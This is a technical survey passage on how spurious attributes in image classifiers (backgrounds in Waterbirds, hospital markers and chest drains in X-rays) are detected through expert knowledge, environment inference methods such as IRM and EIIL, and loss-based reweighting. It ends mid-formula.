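# Finding spurious attributes in image classifiers: domain knowledge, inferred environments, explanations and human inspection

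## Spurious attributes and the steps of detecting them

An image classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to tell the classes apart without anyone writing down a rule. Developers collect a training set of images labelled with the correct classes, then adjust the network's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), aims for the lowest average error over the training set.

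That aim leaves open which properties of an image the network uses. A core attribute, such as the shape of the bird, is part of what makes an image belong to its class. A spurious attribute, such as the lake behind the bird, is correlated with the class in the training data but is not part of what makes an image belong to it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on those from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

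Other writers call such attributes shortcuts, biases, confounders or Clever Hans features. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) observe in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that these terms mostly lack precise definitions and that separate lines of research have grown up around them. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof. A commission of thirteen people found no trickery, but the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could and 2 of 35 when he couldn't, because he was responding to small involuntary movements of people who knew the answer.

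### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The usual test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Class and background together define four groups, a group being all images that share both a class and the presence or absence of an attribute. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives their sizes:

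| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

A classifier that looks only at the background, predicting "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, would be right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, an average accuracy of 95.0%. It would be wrong on the other 240 images, and its worst-group accuracy, its accuracy on the group where it does worst, would be zero.

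Real networks fall in between. Sagawa and colleagues applied standard training to a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and got 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% in the worst group. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training set, so a classifier could misclassify 40% of them and lose less than half a percentage point of average accuracy. When the same researchers stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy fell only to 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, measured 74.9% in the worst group for standard training, and 33.4% after removing the 240 mismatched images from the training set. Standard training evidently produces a wide range of worst-group accuracies, so a figure from one paper is a poor baseline for another.

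### Why an ordinary test set does not reveal the problem

Developers normally test a classifier on images they held back from training. If they split one collection at random, the held-back images contain the same correlation as the rest, and on a random split of Waterbirds the background rule would again score about 95%. The actual Waterbirds test set has equal numbers of each bird on land and on water, so there the rule gets 2,897 of 5,794 images right, exactly half. Sagawa and colleagues point out that they could balance the test set only because they made the images themselves. (For their average accuracy they weighted the groups back to the training proportions, which is why it looks so high.)

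Geirhos and colleagues show the same thing with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules give the same answers on test images drawn in the same way. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned position.

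Worst-group accuracy measures the damage from a spurious attribute that people have already found, but it does not reveal unknown ones by itself. To compute it, someone must first think of the attribute, such as the background, and record it for every test image.

### CelebA and Colored MNIST

Two other datasets are often used alongside Waterbirds. One is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In the version that Sagawa and colleagues used, the class is hair colour, blond or dark, and the spurious attribute is gender. This correlation was already in the photographs. The 162,770 training images include 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men, while the numbers of dark-haired women and men are almost equal. Being a man therefore nearly rules out the label "blond", whereas being a woman is weak evidence for it. Standard training reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in the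 worst group.

Colored MNIST, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), is based on MNIST, a collection of grey handwritten digits. The task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that no rule based on shape can be right more than 75% of the time, and coloured each digit red or green. They created three environments, which are parts of the data within which attributes and labels are related in one fixed way. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. Standard training produced 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, close to the 85% and 10% that colour alone would give.

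*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) reports that the results of repair methods on Waterbirds and CelebA agree only mildly, and that the best method on Waterbirds was second-worst on NICO++, another image dataset. Success on Waterbirds alone is therefore weak evidence that a method works in general.

### Why training settles on the easier cue

In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so using colour helps a network minimise its average error. It is harder to explain why networks come to depend on the background in Waterbirds, since the bird always matches the label and the background doesn't match it in one image out of twenty.

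The common explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit simple patterns ahead of complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme form of it. The researchers joined an MNIST digit and a small photograph into one image, paired so that either half was enough to predict the label. The networks reached 100% accuracy from the digit and did not respond to the photograph, although a network given only the photographs reached 95.4%. In a synthetic task with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, scrambling the simple feature reduced a network's accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the others had no effect.

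Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put a formula to this. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A description consists of the rule itself, which takes L bits to write down, and corrections where the rule predicts imperfectly, which take D extra bits per image on average. For N images the total is L + N × D. A background rule has a small L and a larger D, and a shape rule the reverse, so the shape rule gives the shorter description only when

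N > (L_shape − L_background) / (D_background − D_shape).

The divisor shrinks as the background becomes a better predictor, so a dataset with few mismatched images has to be much larger before the core attribute gives the shorter description. In experiments on a variant of Colored MNIST, networks switched cues in the order the formula predicts. More data does not always help, because with enough images the shortest description may be a complicated rule that first infers which environment an image comes from, and such a rule can fail in a new environment.

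The formula describes an idealised learner, and the experiments used altered images of digits. Steinmann and colleagues also cite cases where networks learned a spurious attribute that was no easier to learn than the core one, and others where the core attribute was noisier. These cases matter for detection because a family of methods assumes that whatever a network learns first or most easily is spurious.

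### Four steps of detection

"Detecting a spurious attribute" covers four steps that papers often don't distinguish: proposing a candidate attribute, showing that the model relies on it, judging that it is spurious, and marking which images contain it.

Candidates can be proposed statistically. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, starts from any attribute whose presence changes the probability of some label. Water backgrounds in Waterbirds qualify because 23% of all training images show a waterbird, compared with 85% of those with water and under 2% of those with land. But webbed feet would qualify too, so the criterion does not separate spurious attributes from core ones. It also applies only to attributes that someone or something has already listed. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations that exist in the world, like waterbirds on water, from those that arise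 when people collect the data, like a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. An ornithologist could predict the water, but predicting the signature would require knowing where the pictures came from.

An attribute can correlate with a label in the data without a particular model relying on it. Reliance is the degree to which a model's prediction changes when someone adds, removes or alters the attribute. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers trained on the same photo collection, in which about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag. Removing the tag sharply weakened one classifier's "horse" prediction and left the other's virtually unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the first classifier's answer from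 "car" to "horse".

A gap in accuracy between groups is weaker evidence than an experiment of this kind. *SpurLens* (2025) found such gaps on Waterbirds in every multimodal language model it examined (general-purpose systems that answer questions about images). It attributes the gaps to spurious correlations, but warns that the models may also err because the pasted pictures look unnatural. Roder and Schweighofer told one such model, Qwen3-VL, to ignore the background, and it still reached only 70.6% accuracy in its worst group, which is consistent with either explanation.

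Whether an attribute is spurious depends on what the classifier is for. As Steinmann and colleagues point out, someone might want to sort the same pictures by habitat, which would make the background the core attribute and the bird the spurious one. Bell and Wang (2024) surveyed the literature in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* and found that very few papers rely on a formal causal definition. Researchers object to a correlation for different reasons: it is irrelevant to the task, it will not hold on new data, a person would not use it, or using it does harm. The metal token on the X-ray is objectionable for all four reasons. A faint pattern in lung tissue that no radiologist can see, but that predicts disease in every hospital, would be objectionable only because a person would not use it, and plenty of doctors would want the classifier to use it anyway.

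Marking means recording which images contain the attribute, and an algorithm can do this without anyone knowing what the attribute is. The method in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) blurs every training image and splits each class into two groups according to whether the network's prediction changes. These are called pseudo-groups because an algorithm guessed them and no person labelled them. The output lists images but does not name the attribute. In *SpurCon* (2026), people have already proposed and judged the attribute before marking begins. An expert marks a few images for each value of the attribute, and the program gives every other image the mark of the examples it most resembles.

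Other methods automate other steps. *UNBOX* (2026) automates the proposing step. It describes in words whatever most strongly activates a classifier, using only the classifier's output probabilities, but does not determine whether those cues are legitimate. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) automates the judging step. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, compares an image with an altered copy and labels the change as relevant or irrelevant to the task. For a glasses classifier, for example, a change to the eyebrows is irrelevant. "Automatic detection" can therefore refer to the automation of different steps, and a person often still does one of them.

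### Where researchers disagree

Researchers disagree on how best to find spurious attributes. Some think experts should name them, because experts know the subject and often how the images were produced. Others rely on environment inference, in which an algorithm splits the training data into environments until it reveals an attribute whose relation to the label changes between them. Researchers who work on explanations prefer to examine the trained network, for instance through heatmaps that show how much each pixel contributed to a prediction, and have a person interpret what they find. The most recent view is that AI systems can propose and test candidates without people.

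The disagreement comes down to four questions:

- Can images and labels alone show which attribute is spurious? The habitat example is a reason for doubt, and formal results set limits here.
- Can explanations reveal an attribute nobody suspects, or do they mainly confirm what the person reading them already had in mind?
- Do automatically found groups hold up when counterexamples are rare? Waterbirds has 56 waterbirds on land, and a real dataset may have none.
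- Who or what can judge that an attribute is spurious: an expert in the subject, the developer who set the task, or another AI system?

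## Naming spurious attributes from domain knowledge

The reason to start with experts is that they know how the images came about. For example, doctors often treat pneumothorax (collapsed lung) by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets out the air trapped around the lung, and the drain is visible on later X-rays. A radiologist can therefore predict, without training a classifier, that many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" will contain a drain. The radiologist also knows that the drain is a consequence of the diagnosis and not a sign of the disease.

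An expert therefore does two of the four steps of detection at once by proposing the attribute and judging that it is spurious. Researchers disagree on whether an AI system could make that judgement instead. The remaining two steps are showing that a model relies on the attribute and marking the images that contain it. Most of the evidence on how well this approach works comes from chest X-rays.

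### Hospitals and scanners

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, describes the pneumonia network that recognised hospitals, partly by a metal token on the scan. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from a hospital network in Indiana.

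They scored their networks by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Much of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the two sets combined.

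An experiment supported this explanation. The researchers built training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every cohort 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied. When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network scored 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, its score rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

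Anyone who knew that the images came from several hospitals could have suspected that the hospital was a spurious attribute, but the scanner was harder to suspect. Pneumonia was more common among Mount Sinai's ward patients than among its emergency patients, and a network could tell the two groups apart without error. The researchers found out why only when they looked through the images by hand. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one department's images had black and white reversed. The hospital's own radiographers presumably knew this. So the right expert to ask is sometimes the person who runs the equipment, since a lung specialist might miss the attribute.

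### COVID-19 detectors and the limits of outside data

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) started from a suspicion about how other developers had assembled their data. Several COVID-19 detectors had been trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the sources would predict the label. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the three worked, calls this worst-case confounding. The researchers rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, taken from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Their networks did well on held-out images from this dataset but lost half of their performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

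To test whether the classifier relied on the left and right markers, they swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, larger changes than those from almost all of 1,000 random patch swaps. The experiment used only one pair of images, but it tested the attribute directly.

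Testing on outside data exposed only part of the fault, because some spurious attributes are the same everywhere. Positive and negative images differed in patient positioning in much the same way in the Spanish data as in the original data, so a classifier that relied on positioning would keep part of its score. Zech and colleagues make a similar point about portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. A classifier that associates these scanners with pneumonia may work well in new hospitals and still be of little use to a doctor. An expert can object to such an attribute even if it never causes a drop in accuracy.

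DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish images. They expected fewer problems because these images came from one region, but found a similar drop on outside data. They ask dataset publishers to routinely report details of patients, hospitals and image processing, so that experts can predict what might leak the label.

### Chest drains

Zech and colleagues had warned that a pneumothorax classifier might learn to detect chest drains. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect in a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain, then marked the drains in the test set and found them in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases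 with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The gap matters because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while a patient with a drain is already receiving treatment.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that its classifier was more confident of pneumothorax when an image contained a drain, even among patients who did not have the disease. This is evidence against the possibility that the cases without drains were just harder to see.

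In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a clinician named chest drains as a likely spurious attribute and approved a plan for dealing with them. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, did most of the remaining work. It built a drain detector and used the detector's output when training the classifier. The AUC on images without drains improved in all five test collections.

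The problem persists in newer models, though the evidence is less clear-cut. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined MedCLIP, a model pre-trained on medical images and text. They left its image network unchanged and attached 17 small classifiers, called probes, at successive depths. For pneumothorax on the NIH images, the last probe reached an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. This small gap does not rule out reliance on drains, because they also split the images without pneumothorax by drain. When every image in a group has a drain, the drain cannot help a classifier tell which ones show pneumothorax.

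They also plotted the probes' confidence, meaning how far the predicted probability was from 0.5. Confidence on images with pneumothorax diverged from the rest only in the last few blocks of the network. Earlier experiments with artificial cues found that small local cues, such as a red square, take effect late in the network, while noise spread over the whole image takes effect early. The late rise is therefore consistent with reliance on drains, but it could also reflect the collapsed lung itself, which is a local feature too. The scanner results were inconclusive because the test set had only four pneumothorax images from one manufacturer's machines.

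Other recent work has found similar attributes. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that a model asked to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays relied heavily on "wiring", such as pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. The heatmaps in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* highlight tubes, wires and annotations. That the same attributes recur supports using experts, because the list they write for one chest X-ray dataset is a good start on the next.

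### From a name to marked images

Once an expert has named an attribute, someone has to identify the images that contain it. The most thorough way is to label every image for the attribute. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, expect this to cost more than ordinary labelling, because the annotator has to understand both the class and the attribute.

Marking drains, though, seems easier than diagnosing disease. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), two data science students with no experience of medical imaging marked X-rays until they had found 300 pneumothorax images with drains. For *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023), two people without medical training marked 3,709 pneumothorax images. Both were certain about 3,543 of them, and the researchers trained a drain detector on part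 of that set. On held-out images, the detector reached an AUC of 0.921 against the annotators' own labels and 0.896 against a radiologist's. By contrast, different sets of pneumonia labels for the same collection hardly agreed. However, the two annotators had first studied medical literature and tutorials, and the researchers doubt that paid crowd workers would do the same.

It takes less work to mark a small subset of images and let an algorithm extend the marks to the rest. Nam and colleagues train a network to predict the attribute from a few marked images, then add its most confident predictions on unmarked images to the training data. This would favour the large groups, where the network becomes confident first, so they adjust the required confidence to add similar numbers from each group. They then train a classifier on the resulting pseudo-groups with Group DRO, which minimises the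 error in the worst group. With 5% of the Waterbirds validation set marked, about 60 images, worst-group accuracy was 87.1%, compared with 89.2% for Group DRO with every training and validation image marked and 72.6% for standard training.

### SpurCon's prototypes

*SpurCon* needs even fewer marks and trains no network to extend them. It works as follows:

1. An expert picks ten images from each group. With two classes and an attribute that is either present or absent, that makes 40 images, 20 for each value of the attribute.
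2. A pretrained image network converts each image into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that places similar images close together.
3. The program averages the 20 embeddings for each value. The average is called a prototype, so there is one for "drain" and one for "no drain", for example.
4. The program compares every other image with both prototypes by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and gives the image the value of the closer one.

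The even spread over classes in the first step is important because if all the examples with drains also showed a pneumothorax, the "drain" prototype would partly represent pneumothorax.

*SpurCon* then uses the marks to train a small network on top of the embeddings. The training pulls images of the same class together, most strongly when they come from the same patient but differ in the spurious attribute. (In Waterbirds, bird species takes the place of the patient.) As a simpler alternative, the paper also uses the marks in an ordinary classifier that gives more weight to images from small groups. The table shows the AUC of the marks and the worst-group accuracy of each classifier.

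| Dataset | Spurious attribute | AUC of marks | Plain classifier | Weighted by marks | *SpurCon* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 0.954 | 58.1% | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Medical devices | 0.973 | 35.6% | 71.0% | 73.0% |
| ISIC 2020 (skin lesions) | Rulers | 0.809 | 0.0% | 58.6% | 65.0% |

On the chest X-rays, nearly all of the improvement came from having the marks, and the special training added only two points. The zero for skin lesions probably reflects the rarity of cancer more than reliance on rulers, because the plain classifier's average accuracy there was 98.2%, the same as a classifier would get by always answering "benign".

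The method tolerates some mistakes by the expert. When the researchers deliberately corrupted 10% of the expert's marks on the skin images, worst-group accuracy fell from 65.0% to 64.0%. With 20% corrupted, it fell to 58.9%, about the same as the simpler weighted classifier's accuracy.

Collecting forty marks can still take a lot of searching. Only 221 of the 17,492 chest X-rays without findings in the training and validation data contained a medical device, so an expert drawing from these X-rays at random would need to look through about 790 to find ten with a device.

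### Costs, blind spots and invisible patterns

Critics object most often to the expense and labour of labelling groups. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) describes group labels as expensive and labour-intensive, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) considers manual labelling infeasible for larger datasets. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that the problem is worse with several attributes, because each new one divides the groups further. Two classes and five binary attributes give 2 × 2⁵ = 64 groups, some of which may be almost empty.

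Some spurious attributes need no extra labelling, because hospitals already record them. For example, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) uses patient sex as the spurious attribute in chest X-rays.

But marks that take little effort to obtain can be wrong. For images without pneumothorax, Pedersen and colleagues used drain labels from a detector trained on Cheplygina and colleagues' annotations. Three of the five images they inspected were labelled "no drain" but contained one. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but the annotations covered only images with pneumothorax, so the detector was applied to a kind of image it had not been trained on.

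A more basic objection is that experts can only list the attributes they think of. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept this, and add that new treatments can make any list obsolete. They reply that experts don't have to write the list in advance. The radiologist in their study measured the drain problem after reading through the network's errors. But the expert has to recognise a pattern in the errors, and may miss a rare one. Joseph Janizek, one of the COVID-19 researchers, told the Allen School that a system may seem to behave well on a few X-rays and that problems become clear only over many.

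People cannot see some patterns, however many images they read. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that sorting images by recorded attributes misses signal properties that clinical records don't include. Zech and colleagues found a similar problem when they divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 of which were each enough for a network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Covering the metal token would therefore have done little to stop the network from identifying the hospital.

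The best defence of relying on domain knowledge is that an expert can name the source of a pattern without seeing the pattern. Zech and colleagues did not know everything that distinguished the hospitals' images, but they knew which hospital each image came from. Once they had equalised the pneumonia rates across hospitals, the performance gap between familiar and new hospitals almost vanished. This works only if someone has recorded the source and each source supplies images of both classes. In the COVID-19 data that DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt, every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another, so the rates could not be equalised and the remedy would have been to collect different data.

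## Inferring environments and finding what changes between them

Many datasets don't record where each image came from. Environment inference is meant to find spurious attributes without such records and without an expert to name them. The reasoning is that if an algorithm can divide the images into two parts so that some attribute predicts the label well in one and badly in the other, that attribute is probably spurious, because a core attribute would predict the label equally well in both.

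### Attributes that predict equally well everywhere

*Invariant Risk Minimization* explains the idea with photographs of cows, mostly in green pastures, and camels, mostly in deserts. In photographs from one country 80% of the cows are on green pasture, and in photographs from another 90% are. The link between cows and green backgrounds is strong in both countries but varies in strength, while the shape of cows stays the same. Someone who keeps the two collections apart can notice this, but developers usually mix their images at random, which hides the difference. The handwritten digits in MNIST, for example, came from different writers working under different conditions, and its makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixtures.

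To state the idea precisely, let Φ(x) be whatever a network extracts from an image x, and let y be the label, coded as 0 or 1. The network is invariant if, for every value h that Φ can take and any two environments e₁ and e₂,

E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂].

E[y | …] is the expected label, which for a 0/1 label is the probability that the label is 1. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) restates the condition as conditional independence, meaning that once you know what the network extracted, the environment gives no further information about the label. In Colored MNIST, shape meets this condition but colour does not, because colour agrees with the label more often in one training environment than in the other. A network that extracts nothing from the image can also meet the condition, so an invariant network must predict the labels well too.

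Training requires a number that measures how far a network is from invariance. *Invariant Risk Minimization* gets one by multiplying the network's output score by a factor w, fixed at 1, and asking in each environment separately whether a slightly larger or smaller w would reduce the error. The method, called IRM after the paper, minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ],

where Rₑ is the average error in environment e and λ sets how much invariance counts against accuracy. Consider a network that uses only colour. Across the two training environments together, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time, so the network's best single level of confidence is 85%. That is too high in the first environment, where the true figure is 80%, and too low in the second, where it is 90%. With the usual logarithmic loss the two slopes are 0.087 and −0.087, and the network pays a penalty.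 A network that uses only shape is 75% confident, which is right in both environments, so both slopes are zero.

If colour had agreed with the label 85% of the time in both environments, it would have passed too. IRM works only if the spurious correlation varies across the training environments, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, stresses. The amount of variation also matters. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the contrast between environments with a number γ and finds that, for one common type of shift, the amount of data needed to recover the invariant part grows as 1/γ², so halving the contrast quadruples the data needed. The paper also shows that, under an assumption about the difficulty of a related problem, some datasets contain an invariant part that an exhaustive search would find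 but no reasonably fast algorithm can.

### Environment Inference for Invariant Learning

IRM starts from known environments and changes the network until the penalty is small. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, turned this around. Their method, EIIL, starts from a fixed network and changes the environments until the penalty is as large as possible. It works as follows:

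1. Train a reference network Φ̃ in the standard way and freeze it. The hope is that it relies on the spurious attribute.
2. Give every training image i a soft assignment qᵢ(e), the probability that the image belongs to environment e. Creager and colleagues used two environments, so a single number per image is enough.
3. Adjust all the q values to maximise the violation of invariance (formula below).
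4. Treat the result as if someone had recorded it, and train a new network from scratch with a method that needs environments, such as IRM or Group DRO.

The quantity to maximise in the third step is

C(Φ̃, q) = ‖ ∇_w R̃ₑ(w · Φ̃, q) ‖, with R̃ₑ(Φ̃, q) = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(e) · ℓ(Φ̃(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Here N is the number of training images, xᵢ and yᵢ are an image and its label, and ℓ is the loss, or error, on that image. R̃ₑ is the error in environment e, with each image weighted by its probability of belonging there. ∇_w is the slope with respect to the factor w, again taken at w = 1, and ‖ ‖ is the size of that slope. This is the penalty from IRM, except that the q values now vary with the network held fixed.

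With two classes and the logarithmic loss, this favours putting all the images the reference network classifies correctly in one environment and all the misclassified ones in the other, because that split makes the slope largest. Each correctly classified image adds a negative amount to the slope, since more confidence would lower the error, and each misclassified image adds a positive amount. Positive and negative amounts cancel when the images share an environment. Creager and colleagues used a faster approximation on a large collection of online comments, and the environments they obtained were exactly the reference network's correct and incorrect cases.

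### Where the split is right

Colored MNIST is the favourable case for EIIL, because standard training produces a network that relies almost entirely on colour. The network misclassifies digits whose colour doesn't match their label, and EIIL puts these digits in a separate environment. The table compares an ideal split of this kind with the dataset's built-in environments.

| Environment | Colour agrees with label | Shape agrees with label |
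|---|---|---|
| Built in, first | 80% | 75% |
| Built in, second | 90% | 75% |
| Inferred, first | 100% | 75% |
| Inferred, second | 0% | 75% |

Colour always indicates the correct label in one inferred environment and the wrong label in the other, while shape is as reliable as before, because the makers of the dataset flipped the labels without regard to colour. No network that uses colour can be invariant across this split. The violation of invariance, by the measure that EIIL maximises, is about five times as large as for the built-in environments.

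Creager and colleagues discarded the built-in environments, inferred new ones with EIIL and trained with IRM on those. Test accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the built-in environments and 13.8% for standard training. The inferred environments worked slightly better than the built-in ones, presumably because the contrast between them was stronger.

They also proved that splitting by agreement is a worst case for a reference network that uses only the spurious attribute. Putting each class in its own environment violates the invariance condition just as badly, since the red digits would then all have one label in the first environment and the other label in the second. That split would be worthless because it depends only on the labels. To rule it out, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*,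 add a term to their own method that penalises any link between environment and label.

Waterbirds is a harder test because standard training produces a network that uses both the bird and the background. EIIL still put most of the waterbirds on land and landbirds on water into the same environment. With Group DRO as the final step, accuracy in the worst group rose from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% when Group DRO used the true groups. Average accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

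Creager and colleagues inferred better environments on Waterbirds with a partly trained reference network. A fully trained one classified every training image correctly, leaving no mistakes to separate. They suspect that networks rely mainly on easy features, such as the background, early in training. Sagawa and colleagues measured 6.7% worst-group accuracy after one pass through the data, which supports this.

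### Where the split is wrong

Creager's doctoral thesis, *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), describes EIIL as exploiting a known fault of standard training, which tends to pick up spurious attributes. EIIL uses the results of standard training to guide its search for a split of the data that reveals these attributes, so it depends on standard training having picked them up.

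Creager and colleagues tested this dependence by changing the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time on average, so shape becomes the better predictor once fewer than 15% of the labels are flipped. With more than 20% flipped, EIIL matched or beat IRM with the built-in environments. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than standard training. Below 10%, it failed, although standard training did well. The reference network relied on shape, so its mistakes were digits whose shape contradicted the label. The split therefore made shape look unstable, and the final step trained a network to avoid it, even though shape was the core attribute. When they used a hand-written colour rule as the reference instead, EIIL worked at every noise level.

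So EIIL exposes whatever attribute the reference network relies on, and someone must have a reason to believe it is spurious. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that learning an invariant network without given environments always requires extra information or a built-in assumption. Later theorems make this limit precise.

Huang and colleagues tried to reduce the dependence on the reference network. They train one network with several outputs, or heads, one for each environment. Each image goes to the head that best predicts its label, and that head trains on it, so the heads come to specialise in different correlations. A second network, trained in alternation with the first, learns to be invariant across the resulting environments. The method penalises splits in which this second network's error differs between environments, which helps to keep core attributes from driving the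 split. Huang and colleagues report that the outcome varies less with the starting network than EIIL's does.

In EIIL, the environments reflect what the reference network learned, but a different network trains on them and may represent the images differently. In *ProME*, Wang and colleagues instead split the images using the network that they are training. They compute a prototype, or average embedding, for each class and give each image a margin, which is its similarity to the prototype of its own class minus its similarity to the closest other prototype. Images below the median margin form one environment and the rest form the other. Across two image datasets and one text dataset, average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels.

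A split at the median suits training because both environments are large, but it isolates counterexamples poorly. Even if all 240 mismatched images in Waterbirds fell below the median, they would make up only a tenth of that half.

### Using a network's mistakes directly

Simpler methods use a model's mistakes directly instead of searching for environments. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) began *Learning from Failure* by testing when a spurious attribute does harm. They used a version of Colored MNIST in which each of the ten digits is assigned its own colour, and 99% of the training images have the colour assigned to their digit. A network trained to recognise the digit scored 50.3% on a test set without the correlation, compared with 96.4% for a network trained without it. When they swapped the roles and trained a network to recognise the colour, with the digit as the spurious attribute,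 it scored 99.97%. The correlation did harm only when the spurious attribute was easier to learn than the core one.

They also tracked the loss during training. When the spurious attribute was easier to learn, the loss on images that fit the correlation quickly dropped to almost zero. The loss on the exceptions rose at first and started to fall only once the model classified the other images almost perfectly. A high loss early in training therefore identifies the exceptions.

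Their method trains two networks side by side. The first, which is meant to be as biased as possible, uses the loss (1 − pʳ)/r, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct label and r is a constant between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each image's influence on the network by pʳ. With r = 0.7, an image at p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its influence, while an image at p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The network therefore keeps improving on easy images and learns little from the exceptions.

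The second network is the one that developers would use. It gives each image the weight

W = L₁ / (L₁ + L₂),

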